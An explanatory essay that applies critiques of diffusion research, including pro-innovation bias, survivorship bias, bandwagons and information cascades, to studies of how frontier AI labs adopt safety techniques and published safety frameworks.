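# Pro-innovation bias and other critiques of diffusion research, applied to studies of how AI labs adopt safety techniques

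## What do diffusion studies measure, and why apply them to AI safety?

Diffusion research is a branch of social science that studies how new practices spread among people or organisations. Researchers have followed farmers adopting weed sprays, doctors prescribing a new antibiotic, and school districts switching to a new way of teaching mathematics. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, a standard textbook of the field, counted 3,085 publications on the subject. The studies ask nearly the same questions: who adopted the practice, when, who they heard about it from, and how early adopters differed from late ones.

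The same questions apply to the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Researchers keep proposing methods for making those models less dangerous, and the companies adopt some but not others. Diffusion theory developed from studies of farmers, and how well it can explain the companies' choices depends a good deal on that origin.

### Hybrid corn in Iowa

Diffusion research started, for most purposes, with Ryan and Gross's *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities* (1943). Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing selected lines of corn, reached Iowa farmers in 1928. According to Rogers, it yielded about 20 percent more per acre than ordinary seed, withstood drought better and suited mechanical pickers. But its vigour lasted only one generation, so farmers who adopted it had to buy seed every year instead of saving it from their best plants.

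Bryce Ryan was a professor of rural sociology at Iowa State University, and Neal Gross was the graduate student who did most of the interviewing. In the summer of 1941 they questioned all 259 farmers in two small communities west of the university. Each man said when he had decided to adopt the seed, how he had heard about it at each stage, and how much of his corn land he had planted with it each year. He also gave his age, schooling, income and farm size, the farm magazines he read and how often he went to Des Moines, the nearest large city. The year of adoption became the thing to explain, and the other answers became the candidate explanations. (Accounts of the study differ in places: Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* has 300 farmers and a start in 1942.)

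All but two of the 259 farmers had adopted the seed by the time of the interviews. Only 10 percent had adopted it by 1933, five years after it came out, but 40 percent had by 1936, and the share kept rising until few farmers were left to adopt. Rogers puts the average gap between first hearing of the seed and adopting it at about nine years, while an Iowa extension booklet, *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, puts it at seven. Every adopter first tried the seed on part of his land. Farmers usually heard about the seed from salesmen, but neighbours did more to persuade them. The earliest adopters tended to have bigger farms, higher incomes and more schooling.

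The seed's profitability matters more than any of these findings. Rogers thought it was undoubtedly profitable for every farmer in the study, and said most innovations studied since have had a far smaller advantage. A farmer who delayed planting such a profitable seed lost money each year, so it made sense to ask what held him back. Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, described that part of their work as an inquiry into "technological conservatism and its antithesis". The date of adoption could serve as a rough measure of good judgement only because the seed was profitable. Later researchers nevertheless used the same design, a single round of interviews after the event, to study practices whose value was less firmly established.

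### The vocabulary

An *innovation* is an idea, practice or object that is new to those who might adopt it. The definition does not require it to be new to the world or to be an improvement, although Rogers, who defines the term similarly, says people generally assume a technological innovation has some benefit.

*Adoption* is the decision to use an innovation, which is separate from announcing that decision or carrying it out well. In Rogers's model, a person learns of the innovation, forms a view of it, decides whether to use it, puts it to use, and then looks for confirmation that the choice was right. Some people reverse their decision at this last stage.

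The *rate of adoption* is how fast a group takes up an innovation. Researchers usually measure it as the time a given percentage of members takes to adopt. *Innovativeness* is how early an individual member adopts compared with the rest of the group. Rogers divides members into five adopter categories by innovativeness. He assumes that adoption dates follow a bell-shaped curve and sets the category boundaries using the average date and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the dates scatter around the average).

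| Category | Date of adoption | Share of adopters | Out of 259 | Out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | more than two standard deviations before the average | 2.5% | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Early adopters | between two and one before | 13.5% | 35 | 1.6 |
| Early majority | between one before and the average | 34% | 88 | 4.1 |
| Late majority | between the average and one after | 34% | 88 | 4.1 |
| Laggards | more than one after | 16% | 41 | 1.9 |

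The last two columns apply the shares to a group the size of the Iowa sample and to a group of a dozen, where the "innovators" come to less than a third of one member. Rogers acknowledges that the categories are a convenience. Innovativeness is continuous, with no natural breaks, and the scheme has no place for those who never adopt. He also concedes that "laggard" is a bad name, though he suspects that any replacement would soon sound insulting too.

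The *S-curve* is a plot of the running total of adopters over time. It rises slowly while a few people try the innovation, steepens as many follow, and flattens when hardly anyone is left to adopt it. Rogers explains the steep part by contagion, meaning that people adopt because others like them have adopted and told them how it went.

### Labs, techniques and frameworks

A *frontier lab* is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. A *safety technique* is a technical method meant to make a model less dangerous or easier to check, such as a filter that blocks requests to a chatbot for help with building a weapon. A *safety framework* is a lab's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and limit them. In its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability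 until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. *Safety practice* covers techniques, frameworks and any other safety measure a lab may adopt.

People who work on safety techniques outside the labs have a reason to read diffusion research, because a published technique protects nobody until labs use it. Rogers says one of the theory's main attractions in any field is that it offers help to people who have paid for research and want it used. He adds that the theory had yet to prove it could do this in practice.

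Diffusion research appeals to AI safety researchers partly because of cautionary tales like the one Everett Rogers tells about scurvy. In 1601 an English captain, James Lancaster, gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. Most of them stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. A safety researcher who believes that a good technique is going unused will worry about a similar delay.

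The theory also seems to offer a plan of action. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003) traces how American farm advisers took the corn study to mean that if they won over the innovative farmers, the others would follow. Applied to AI, the plan would be to win over one or two leading labs and expect the rest to copy them. It is an open question whether a dozen competing companies would imitate each other that way, and the Iowa data are not enough to answer it.

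### Counts, scorecards and case histories

Studies of safety practices at AI labs take three main forms, and each has a counterpart in the older literature.

The simplest measure is a count of the labs that have a given practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is an example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025 and looked for elements the frameworks shared. All twelve describe measures against misuse of a released model. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Seven include plans for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities.

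These counts cover only what the documents contain, not what the companies do. How widespread the policies look also depends on the denominator. METR reports that sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish such a policy and that four more have since joined them, so the twelve could be measured as a share of those twenty. METR also says that it introduced the concept of these policies in 2023, which does not make its count wrong but does mean that it is counting the spread of its own idea. Similarly, the Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station paid for the study of a seed that Iowa State's scientists had helped to develop.

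A *scorecard* rates each AI lab by the safety practices that it publishes or that outsiders know it to use, and usually ranks the labs. Diffusion researchers have long done something similar. In a 1966 survey of 1,207 Brazilian farmers, Rogers and his colleagues gave each farmer a single innovativeness score based on a number of new farming ideas. Such a score measures how much someone has adopted and how early, but judging whether the ideas were any good requires other evidence.

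A case history follows one practice through one organisation, or a few, to try to reconstruct how the decision was made. Rogers opens his book with one about Nelida, a health worker who tried to persuade the women of Los Molinos, a village in Peru, to boil their drinking water, and largely failed. She talked to them about germs, which made no sense within their own beliefs about illness, and the poorer women distrusted her as an outsider. A count would have shown only that few women in Los Molinos adopted the practice. The case history supplies reasons, but it depends on what the people involved remember and are willing to tell, which can be a serious limitation at a company with trade secrets.

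### How labs differ from farmers

The most obvious difference is that there are far fewer AI labs than Iowa farmers. In a group of twelve labs, one lab changing its mind moves the adoption rate by more than eight percentage points. Labs also make decisions differently. The Iowa farmer made what Rogers calls an optional decision, which means he could decide for himself. In a company, a few people with authority decide and others carry out the decision. Rogers warns that such decisions are quick but often get circumvented as they are carried out.

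Labs also compete with each other and keep some of their work secret. An Iowa farmer could look over the fence at his neighbour's corn and ask him about it. Farmers competed to some extent too, since larger harvests on the farms that adopt an innovation can lower the price for everyone, a point that *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* takes from later critics. But a farmer had little to gain by hiding his seed. A lab that has found a better way to train or check its models may prefer to keep the details to itself, which leaves other labs with less to imitate and researchers with less evidence of who has adopted the technique.

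A farmer who bought the seed got the extra corn. The dangers that safety frameworks address, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, would fall largely on people who neither own the lab nor use its products, while the precautions cost the lab money, delay its work and annoy its customers. The lab improves its reputation and avoids some trouble, but probably captures less than the full benefit. So a lab may reject a technique that works, out of the same self-interest that led the farmer to buy the seed. Its refusal is weaker evidence against the technique than a farmer's refusal would be against a seed.

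Finally, it may be that nobody knows how well the technique works. The farmer had a trial plot and could see the result every autumn. A lab using a technique meant to prevent a rare disaster can't learn much from a year without one, because most years would probably pass without a disaster anyway. The lab can still learn something by testing a filter against known tricks and counting how many get through, but it is much harder to tell how the filter would fare against a determined attacker with a new trick.

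These last two differences support opposite interpretations of a lab not adopting a technique. It may be a serious failure if outsiders get most of the benefit, or sound judgement if the technique's worth is unknown. Diffusion studies mainly measure the date of adoption, which isn't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

### The criticisms

By 1983 Rogers thought that a lack of criticism might have been diffusion research's greatest weakness, and he set out four criticisms of the field, including his own work. The *pro-innovation bias* is the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation, quickly, and without changing or rejecting it. The *individual-blame bias* explains non-adoption by the faults of the non-adopter when the cause may lie in the surrounding system. The *recall problem* is the error introduced by asking adopters afterwards when and why they adopted. The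 issue of *equality* is about who gains and who loses as an innovation spreads, since help that goes first to the wealthy and well informed can widen the gap between them and everyone else. A fifth problem is that very different causes can produce the same S-shaped rise in total adoption, and a dozen adopters give a researcher very few data points for telling those causes apart.

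## What is the pro-innovation bias, and how does it enter a study?

In 1983, Rogers described the pro-innovation bias as four assumptions found in most diffusion research: everyone should adopt an innovation, they should adopt it faster, nobody should re-invent it (change it while adopting it), and nobody should reject it. Researchers seldom state these assumptions, which Rogers thought made the bias more dangerous. Leaving them unstated also makes them harder for readers to dispute.

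Each assumption can fail without the others. A machine that pays for itself on a large farm may never do so on a small one, so universal adoption would leave some farmers poorer. Rapid adoption is good only if the innovation is good, and people who wait a few years can learn from earlier adopters' mistakes. Rogers says the field did not recognise re-invention for about its first thirty-five years. Researchers assumed that an innovation passed unchanged from one adopter to the next, when adopters were often altering it to suit conditions they knew better than its promoters did. Some innovations, such as cigarettes when they were new, deserve rejection. A campaign to stop people taking up smoking belongs to the study of diffusion as much as a campaign to sell hybrid corn does, but Rogers complained that researchers had neglected campaigns to prevent adoption.

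### Infant formula

Rogers's main illustration is the spread of bottle feeding among poor mothers in Latin America, Africa and Asia in the 1960s and 1970s. Several multinational companies advertised powdered infant formula there as a replacement for breast milk, mainly on radio and in newspapers. The advertisements showed fat, happy babies with young, beautiful mothers, and presented the bottle as something prosperous, educated families used. Company employees wearing nurses' uniforms promoted formula to new mothers in maternity wards. By Rogers's account, bottle feeding rose from 5 percent of babies to more than 50 percent in many countries.

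Formula is safe for a family that can afford enough of it and has clean water to mix it with, but most of these families had neither. The powder could cost up to a third of a family's income, so mothers diluted it to make it last. They mixed it with polluted water they couldn't boil, and bacteria multiplied in bottles they couldn't clean properly. The babies got diarrhoea and became malnourished. Some recovered after a month or two of intravenous feeding in hospital, then fell ill again when they went home and returned to bottle-feeding.

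Rogers says that diarrhoea often killed up to half of all babies in many countries, but he gives no source for the figure and does not estimate how many of the deaths were due to formula. The case doesn't depend on the number, though. Whether formula was safe depended on where it was prepared, so a general verdict on it would not have helped a mother without clean water.

Researchers following the Iowa pattern would have recorded a success and looked for whatever was holding back the mothers who still breastfed. People usually drop a bad innovation once they have tried it, but only if they can connect the damage with its cause. Many parents instead blamed the diarrhoea on the evil eye, the glance of an envious person, and tied a red thread around the baby's wrist to ward it off.

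In the 1950s and 1960s, infant formula companies based their advertising partly on the findings of diffusion research. From the late 1970s, diffusion researchers studied how to persuade parents to stop bottle-feeding, and some of them helped governments promote breastfeeding.

### How the field acquired the bias

Part of the explanation is historical. Rogers thought that if the field had started with something less profitable than hybrid corn, it might have avoided the bias, or at least noticed it. He and Floyd Shoemaker did point it out in two pages of a 1971 book. Downs and Mohr (1976) extended the criticism in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Innovation*. They mainly wanted to explain why findings about innovation in organisations were so unstable, but in a passage that Rogers quotes, they also remarked that "the act of innovating is still heavily laden with positive value". They wrote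 that people had lost their faith in progress and growth but still saw innovativeness, much like efficiency, as a quality that any organisation ought to have.

That criticism applies to more than enthusiasm for particular innovations. If innovativeness is a virtue in itself, an organisation that adopts ten new practices is better than one that adopts five, whatever the practices are. Innovativeness scores and scorecards of AI labs both make it very easy for readers to draw that conclusion.

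Rogers admitted that researchers had done very little about the bias in the twelve years after he and Shoemaker noted it. He thought funding, the available evidence and the choice of cases all helped to sustain it.

Agencies whose purpose was to promote innovations provided much of the funding, hired diffusion researchers as consultants and gave jobs to their students. In one of Rogers's examples, a manufacturer of home computers might ask for a study of how its product was spreading and for advice on how to speed this up. The researcher starts from the manufacturer's question and is unlikely to ask whether most households need the computer at all. Rogers wondered how the field would have developed if a farmers' organisation, such as the Iowa Farm Bureau Federation, had sponsored the corn study, or if the American Medical Association, rather than the drug company Pfizer, had sponsored Columbia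 University's study of a new drug. He thought even the name "diffusion" reflected the promoter's point of view. He suggested that if potential adopters had had more influence, researchers might have called their subject "innovation seeking" or "the evaluation of innovations".

Innovations that spread are also easier to study, because they have plenty of adopters to interview. To study one that failed, a researcher has to find people who considered and rejected it, or who used it for a while and stopped, and usually nobody has kept a list of them. If re-invention has left each adopter with a different version, the researcher must also decide which versions count as adoption.

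Even researchers with no sponsor to please tend to study innovations that are spreading quickly, because these look more interesting and more relevant to policy. Rogers thought this source of bias was especially dangerous because it is largely unintentional.

As a result, he wrote, the field knew more about innovations that spread fast than about slow ones, more about adoption than rejection, and more about continued use than discontinuance (dropping an innovation after adopting it). These gaps also weaken conclusions about the innovations that succeeded. Suppose a study of twenty innovations that spread widely finds that people could try all of them on a small scale before committing. The study can't show that this helped them spread, because people may have been able to try most of the failed innovations on a small scale too.

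### Learning only from survivors

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), the organisation theorist Jerker Denrell described a closely related error, which concerns organisations that disappear rather than the disappearing innovations that worried Rogers. Managers learn by watching other companies, but they can watch only the ones that have survived, and business books concentrate on the most successful of those. Denrell showed that a risky practice can seem to improve performance among the survivors even if it is unrelated to performance when failed companies are included.

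Suppose that an industry starts with 200 firms. A hundred of them use a cautious practice, and each makes a profit of $10 million a year. The other hundred use a risky practice, and fifty of them make $30 million each while fifty lose $10 million each. The average profit is $10 million in both groups. Then the fifty firms that are losing money close down. A researcher who studies the industry afterwards finds that the firms with the risky practice make three times as much as those with the cautious one.

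| Practice | Results, in $ million | Average of all 100 firms | Firms that survive | Average of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 firms make 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Risky | 50 make 30, 50 lose 10 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Risky, with bigger losses | 50 make 30, 50 lose 50 | −10 | 50 | 30 |

In the last row, the losses are larger, and the risky practice now costs its users an average of $10 million each. The survivors look exactly as they did before. Even a careful study of them could not show whether the practice was neutral or ruinous, because the evidence of the losses lies in the fifty firms that went out of business.

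Krakovsky (2004) describes how Denrell came to the idea, in an article for Stanford's business school, where he was teaching. At a seminar on people who had founded several companies, the speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad idea costs the most when its backer won't give up and has persuaded others to pay for it. He also asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, and they said they hadn't because they were interested in success.

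If researchers interview surviving organisations about an innovation that is still in use, their study can miss both failed organisations and failed innovations. The Iowa interviews left out anyone who had given up farming since the seed arrived. This omission probably had little effect on the findings, because the seed was good and farmers tried it on part of their land first. It would matter a great deal in a study of a practice that could bankrupt its adopters.

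Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, tried to measure how far the choice of successful cases distorts results in practice. They needed a setting where failures are recorded as clearly as successes, so they used the vocabulary of the *New York Times*. They took all 662,868 words that first appeared in the paper's archive between 1990 and 2006, including misspellings, and counted how often the paper used each one every year. "iPod" caught on and stayed popular, while "Lewinsky" rose and then fell. Most words never caught on, and 63 percent appeared only once.

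Denrell and Kovács tested whether popularity has momentum, so that a word whose use grew last year tends to get a further boost this year. Across all the words, a rise in the previous year instead lowered the expected number of mentions by about 21 percent, other things being equal. They then repeated the analysis on only the 977 words that had behaved like fads, peaking at more than 54 mentions in a year and later falling below 7. Among these words, a rise seemed to increase the expected number by about 12 percent, although the estimate was only weakly significant. A researcher who studied only the fads might therefore have concluded that popularity has momentum.

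Selection may not explain the whole reversal. Denrell and Kovács ran the same test on simulated data with a true effect of 0.10, and choosing only the fads raised the estimate to only 0.12. They suggest that momentum may be real for things that are already popular, because only those seem fashionable. A newspaper can also start using a new word for free, unlike a farmer, who has to buy new seed. Still, the experiment shows that researchers who sample only once-popular cases can get even the direction of an effect wrong, and that they cannot detect the error from that sample alone.

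### Rogers's remedies

Rogers wanted researchers to collect data while an innovation is still spreading, preferably at two or more points in time. Nobody knows at that stage whether the innovation will succeed, so researchers record failures as well as successes. When Rogers tried this himself, the agency promoting the innovation used his first results to design new strategies, so his later data described a process that his study had altered.

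He also urged researchers to choose the innovations they study more carefully, and to compare a success with a failure in the same group. His example of a failure was seat belt use in the United States, which had levelled off at about 20 to 25 percent. Seat belts save lives, so the example shows that a good innovation can fail to spread. A researcher who tried to avoid the pro-innovation bias by trusting the majority's judgement would have concluded that drivers were right not to wear them.

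Rogers also urged researchers to accept that people often have sensible reasons for rejecting, dropping or altering an innovation. He even wrote that the decision is always right in the eyes of the person making it, at least at the time. This helps researchers explain a decision, since the explanation has to start from what the person knew and wanted. But it doesn't help them judge the decision, because the mothers who switched to formula also thought they were right.

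Two further remedies are to study what happened before the innovation reached its potential adopters, including who decided that it should spread, what it was meant to replace and why anyone had paid to develop it, and to ask people why they adopted it. Rogers found it strange that researchers had seldom asked, though he granted that some adopters can't or won't say. Researchers often assumed that the motive was money. But in a 1969 study of health organisations, Lawrence Mohr, who later co-wrote the paper with Downs, concluded that they adopted most of their new programmes and technologies more to gain prestige than to be effective. Rogers guessed that profit might matter more in private companies, but said that too few people had studied the question for anyone to know. If Mohr's finding does carry over to companies, a leading company's adoption of a practice is weak evidence that the practice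 works.

Rogers even called for some studies with an "anti-innovation bias" to balance the existing ones. Such studies would fill gaps by examining failures. But a researcher who sets out to find harm can be just as selective as one who sets out to find benefits, and combining two biased sets of cases doesn't produce a fair sample. Where possible, it is better to do what Denrell and Kovács did with words, which was to list all the candidates first and then see what became of each.

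### Has the bias gone away?

Researchers who study the pro-innovation bias say that it has persisted. Gripenberg, Sveiby and Segercrantz (2012), in *Challenging the Innovation Paradigm*, searched a large database for articles with "innovation" in the title that dealt with its undesirable consequences. They found 26, or about one in a thousand, and reported that the proportion had not changed since the 1960s.

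The number is strikingly low, partly because of the choice of search term. A toxicologist who studies the effects of a new pesticide has no reason to put "innovation" in the title. Sveiby, Gripenberg and colleagues, in *Unintended and Undesirable Consequences of Innovation*, acknowledge that researchers in other fields discuss these harms under other theories. They regard this separation as potentially dangerous for society, presumably because people who study how to spread innovations may never read the research on the damage. They also surveyed opinion on why harms receive so little attention. The top explanations were pro-innovation bias among researchers and the vested interests of funding agencies. Rogers had argued much the same, but a survey can only show that other people share his suspicion.

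Godin and Vinck (2017) argue in *Critical Studies of Innovation*, a collection of essays, that theories of innovation differ in many ways but share a bias in its favour. They say theorists dismiss resistance as irrational and overlook people who do not use an innovation. The essays are meant to fill some of the gaps that Rogers had listed. According to a review by Bok, the contributors write about the deliberate withdrawal of products such as pesticides, companies that choose to innovate slowly or not at all, and what people learn from failed innovations. One chapter traces the history of the word "innovation", which people used as an accusation against their enemies around the time of the Reformation. Brandão and Bagattolli (2023), in *Bringing Fences Down*, date the word's favourable meaning to the twentieth century. They conclude that the bias survives both in innovation studies and in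 the more critical field of science and technology studies, and they insist that critics of the bias are not campaigning against innovation.

Bok enjoyed the collection but noticed that its contributors are better at finding other scholars' omissions than at looking for their own. These critics also form a fairly small circle. Brandão, Segercrantz and Sveiby all wrote for *Critical Studies of Innovation*, and the last two also helped to count the 26 articles. In an encyclopedia entry, *Negative consequences*, Segercrantz and Sveiby (2025) still argue that scholars of organisational innovation have neglected its harms, though they write that a critical field is emerging. The critics' complaint is more credible because Denrell and Kovács, who work with statistical models and have no obvious stake in the argument, made a similar one in 2015. They found that most research on the spread of practices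 paid little attention to abandonment, and that most empirical studies examined practices that were or had once been popular.

### When the bias does no harm

Rogers includes a reply from J. D. Eveland, whom he calls an astute observer of the field and who saw nothing inherently wrong with favouring innovation. Eveland wrote in 1979 that many innovations are good by almost any standard and that "encouraging their spread can be viewed as virtually a public duty". Sailors died of scurvy while the British Navy went without citrus juice, which strongly supports his view. Rogers partly agreed, because he thought most diffusion programmes benefited most of the people who adopted what they promoted. A health agency with strong evidence that a vaccine works has no reason to pretend to be neutral about it.

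But Eveland, who was defending the promotion of good innovations, still thought researchers should understand the people who refuse them. Even when an innovation is overwhelmingly advantageous, potential adopters may judge it by different values, and a researcher has to be able to see it as they do. The Peruvian health worker who urged villagers to boil their water was giving good advice, but her confidence in it did not help explain why most of the women ignored it.

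It is safe to assume that people should adopt an innovation when there is good evidence, other than its popularity, that it helps people in their situation. Infant formula does not meet this standard, because its popularity was not evidence that it helped and its good record came from families with clean water and enough money. Hybrid corn does meet it, because the farmers could weigh the harvest from their own land.

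The bias also does no harm to questions that have the same answer whether or not the innovation works. A researcher who asks whether farmers first heard about a seed from salesmen or from neighbours does not need to know if the seed was worth buying. Similarly, the accuracy of METR's count of published safety frameworks does not depend on whether the frameworks make anyone safer. The bias enters when someone treats the count as a measure of safety. A company that promised a framework and never published one has broken its promise, but the lack of a framework makes it more dangerous only if the frameworks work.

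## Can a practice spread widely without working?

A useless practice can spread widely because organisations sometimes adopt things that a regulator requires, consultants recommend or rivals already have. If organisations adopted practices only after finding out that they worked, popularity would be good evidence of a practice's worth, and the pro-innovation bias would do little harm.

### Four ways for a practice to spread

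The management scholar Eric Abrahamson thought that most diffusion research could not explain why inefficient innovations spread or why organisations reject efficient ones. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991), he sorted the possible explanations by whether organisations outside a group influence what its members adopt, and whether the members imitate others because they are unsure what works.

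| | Members do not imitate | Members imitate because they are unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No outside influence | Efficient choice | Fad |
| Outside influence | Forced selection | Fashion |

Most diffusion researchers assumed that innovations spread through efficient choice. Each organisation works out what it needs, judges the innovation for itself and adopts it if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The spread of hybrid corn in Iowa fits this explanation fairly well. When every adopter has chosen this way, a practice's popularity is strong evidence of whether it works.

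Under forced selection, a government or another powerful body imposes the practice, so it can spread whether or not it helps the organisations that adopt it. The same body can also block a practice that would have helped them.

In a fashion, outside organisations can't compel anyone to adopt a practice, but they supply the examples that unsure organisations copy. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) calls these outsiders fashion setters. *Clashing Fashions and Institutions* (Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues, 2015) counts consulting firms, business media, industry associations and business schools among them. It describes how American companies moved from management by objectives to job enrichment, then to quality circles (groups of employees who meet to solve problems at work), total quality management, business process re-engineering and Six Sigma. Fashion can end good practices as well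 as spread bad ones, because consultants can charge more for a new technique than for one that everybody already knows, and so have a reason to criticise the old one even if it works.

A fad can spread through a group without outsiders because the members copy each other, and each new adopter makes the practice look more attractive to the rest.

A practice may spread in several of these ways at once. METR found twelve AI companies with published safety frameworks. A lab may have written its framework because it expected the framework to prevent harm, because governments had asked for one, because METR had proposed the idea, or because its rivals already had one. The count of twelve would be the same whichever reasons applied.

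The reasons for adopting a practice can also change as it spreads. In 1974 Richard Rumelt tested the idea that companies split into divisions because they had begun selling many kinds of product. Diversified companies were more likely to adopt the structure from the 1940s to the 1960s, but not afterwards. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, take this as a sign that early adopters had a problem to solve and later ones adopted for some other reason. They list studies of other innovations that found the same pattern. The pattern suggests that later companies were imitating but doesn't establish it, because they may have found a use for divisions that Rumelt did not measure.

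### Bandwagons

Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*, built a mathematical model of how adoption by some organisations puts two kinds of pressure on others to adopt. Institutional pressure is the fear of looking abnormal to investors, customers or regulators when most similar organisations have adopted. Competitive pressure is the fear of falling behind if the innovation succeeds. A manager may prefer a small loss that all her rivals share to a small chance of being the only one to miss out.

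In the model, each firm starts with its own estimate of what the innovation would earn it. It then adds the pressure from earlier adopters, and it adopts if the total is above zero:

total = own estimate + (ambiguity × number of adopters so far)

A firm facing an ambiguous innovation may know neither the possible outcomes nor their odds, whereas a gambler at a roulette wheel, who faces ordinary risk, knows both. The more ambiguous the returns, the more each earlier adoption influences a firm's decision to adopt.

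Suppose six firms are considering a practice, and each adoption makes the practice look $2 million more valuable to the others. Their own estimates of its value, in millions, are +1, −1, −3, −5, −7 and −12, so only the first firm expects to gain.

| Round | Adopters so far | Pressure | Next firm's own estimate | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | Firm 1 adopts |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | Firm 2 adopts |
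| 3 | 2 | 4 | −3 | +1 | Firm 3 adopts |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | −5 | +1 | Firm 4 adopts |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | −7 | +1 | Firm 5 adopts |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | −12 | −2 | Firm 6 does not adopt |

Five of the six firms adopted the practice, although four of them expected to lose money on it. If the second firm had expected to lose $3 million instead of $1 million, the bandwagon would have stopped at one adopter, even though the average estimate would hardly have changed. With so few firms, one manager's estimate can determine whether a practice looks like a failure or an industry standard.

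These numbers are invented, but Abrahamson and Rosenkopf found the same two results when they simulated the model. Most of a group may adopt an innovation that most of its members expect to lose from, and small differences between groups can greatly affect how far it spreads.

In the 1999 paper, Rosenkopf and Abrahamson added reputation to the model, so that firms paid more attention to an admired adopter than to an obscure one. They simulated groups of 20 firms in which the average firm expected a loss, and ran each combination of settings 500 times. The innovation spread furthest when the firms that favoured it from the start were also the most admired. Winning over one or two leading AI labs might well lead the others to adopt a safety technique, but in the simulations the same approach spread an innovation that lost most firms money.

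Rosenkopf and Abrahamson also modeled firms that learn how earlier adopters fared. Bandwagons still occurred when earlier adopters had done badly, because firms heard about it late and gave the news less weight the more ambiguous they thought the returns were. When ambiguity was very low, the innovation did not spread far, regardless of which firms adopted it first.

The model assumes that each adoption puts pressure on the remaining firms, so it can't show that real firms feel any. If the assumed pressure is strong enough, almost any practice will spread. The simulations are more useful for showing that a few optimists are enough to start the process, and that no firm has to be foolish or badly wrong about its own prospects.

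### Information cascades

Organisations can also copy a mistake when they feel no pressure to conform and care only about making the right choice. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this can happen through an information cascade, which starts when people who can see what others have decided have good reason to follow them and ignore their own evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a journal referee knows that two other journals have turned down an article, which gives him a reason to reject it even if he rather likes it.

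Suppose six AI labs decide one after another whether to adopt a safety technique. Good and bad techniques are equally common. Each lab runs a private test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. Each lab can see the earlier labs' decisions, but not their test results. A lab that finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first lab has only its own test result, so it adopts the technique if that result is favourable. The second lab also adopts it if its own test is favourable. If the second lab's test is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and the lab decides by tossing a coin.

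Now suppose both labs have adopted the technique. If it is good, the first lab had a 70 percent chance of adopting it. The second had an 85 percent chance, which is 70 percent from a favourable test plus half of the remaining 30 percent from the coin. The chance of both adopting was therefore 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595. If the technique is bad, that chance was 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195. Since good and bad techniques are equally common, the probability that this one is good is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75 percent.

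The third lab can work this out as well. If its own test is unfavourable, the probability falls to about 57 percent, which is still better than even, so it adopts anyway. It would also have adopted after a favourable test, so others can't infer its test result from its decision. The fourth, fifth and sixth labs are then in the same position. All six labs adopt the technique, but an observer who knows how they decided should be no more confident that it works than after the second adoption.

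The observer could learn much more if each lab had relied only on its own test. The chance of six favourable tests is about 0.118 for a good technique and 0.0007 for a bad one, so six independent adoptions would make it more than 99 percent likely that the technique is good.

| Labs that have adopted, with no rejections | Probability it is good, if labs watch each other | Probability it is good, if labs decide independently |
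|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 75% | 93% |
| 4 | 75% | 97% |
| 5 | 75% | 99% |
| 6 | 75% | 99.4% |

When the labs watch each other, there is almost a one in five chance that all six will adopt a bad technique. If they decided independently, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. There is also almost a one in five chance that all six will reject a good technique, because if the first two labs reject it, the rest will too. A researcher who saw that no lab used it could easily conclude that it didn't work.

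Better tests do far more than additional adopters to raise the odds that an adopted technique works. If each test were right 90 percent of the time, six adoptions would make it 94 percent likely that the technique was good, compared with 57 percent if each test were right only 55 percent of the time. Tests of a technique meant to prevent a rare disaster may well be closer to 55 percent accurate than to 90.

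Bikhchandani and colleagues thought their theory was especially good at explaining why mass behaviour can change suddenly. A cascade is based on very little evidence, so a little more can end it. In the example, one published test with an unfavourable result, no more accurate than the labs' own, would lower the probability from 75 to 57 percent, low enough for a seventh lab to go by its own test again. If the six labs had decided independently, the same result would hardly matter.

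Labs are also less likely to follow each other into a wrong choice if they share their test results as well as their decisions. If the six labs pooled their results and went with the majority, tossing a coin when the results split three to three, they would choose wrongly about 16 percent of the time. When they see only each other's decisions, they settle on the wrong choice about 25 percent of the time.

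The example shows that the number of adopters is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence unless we know how many judged the technique for themselves. The 75 percent figure is not an estimate for any actual technique, because real labs don't decide in a fixed order, can change their minds, and publish some of their research, and a technique that suits one lab may not suit another.

### Medical practices that failed their tests

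To find out whether useless practices become popular, researchers need practices that were properly tested after many people had adopted them. Medicine has more of these than most fields, because doctors use many treatments for years before anyone runs a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the treatment or to an alternative. When a trial shows that an established practice is no better than what came before it, or than doing less, researchers call this a medical reversal.

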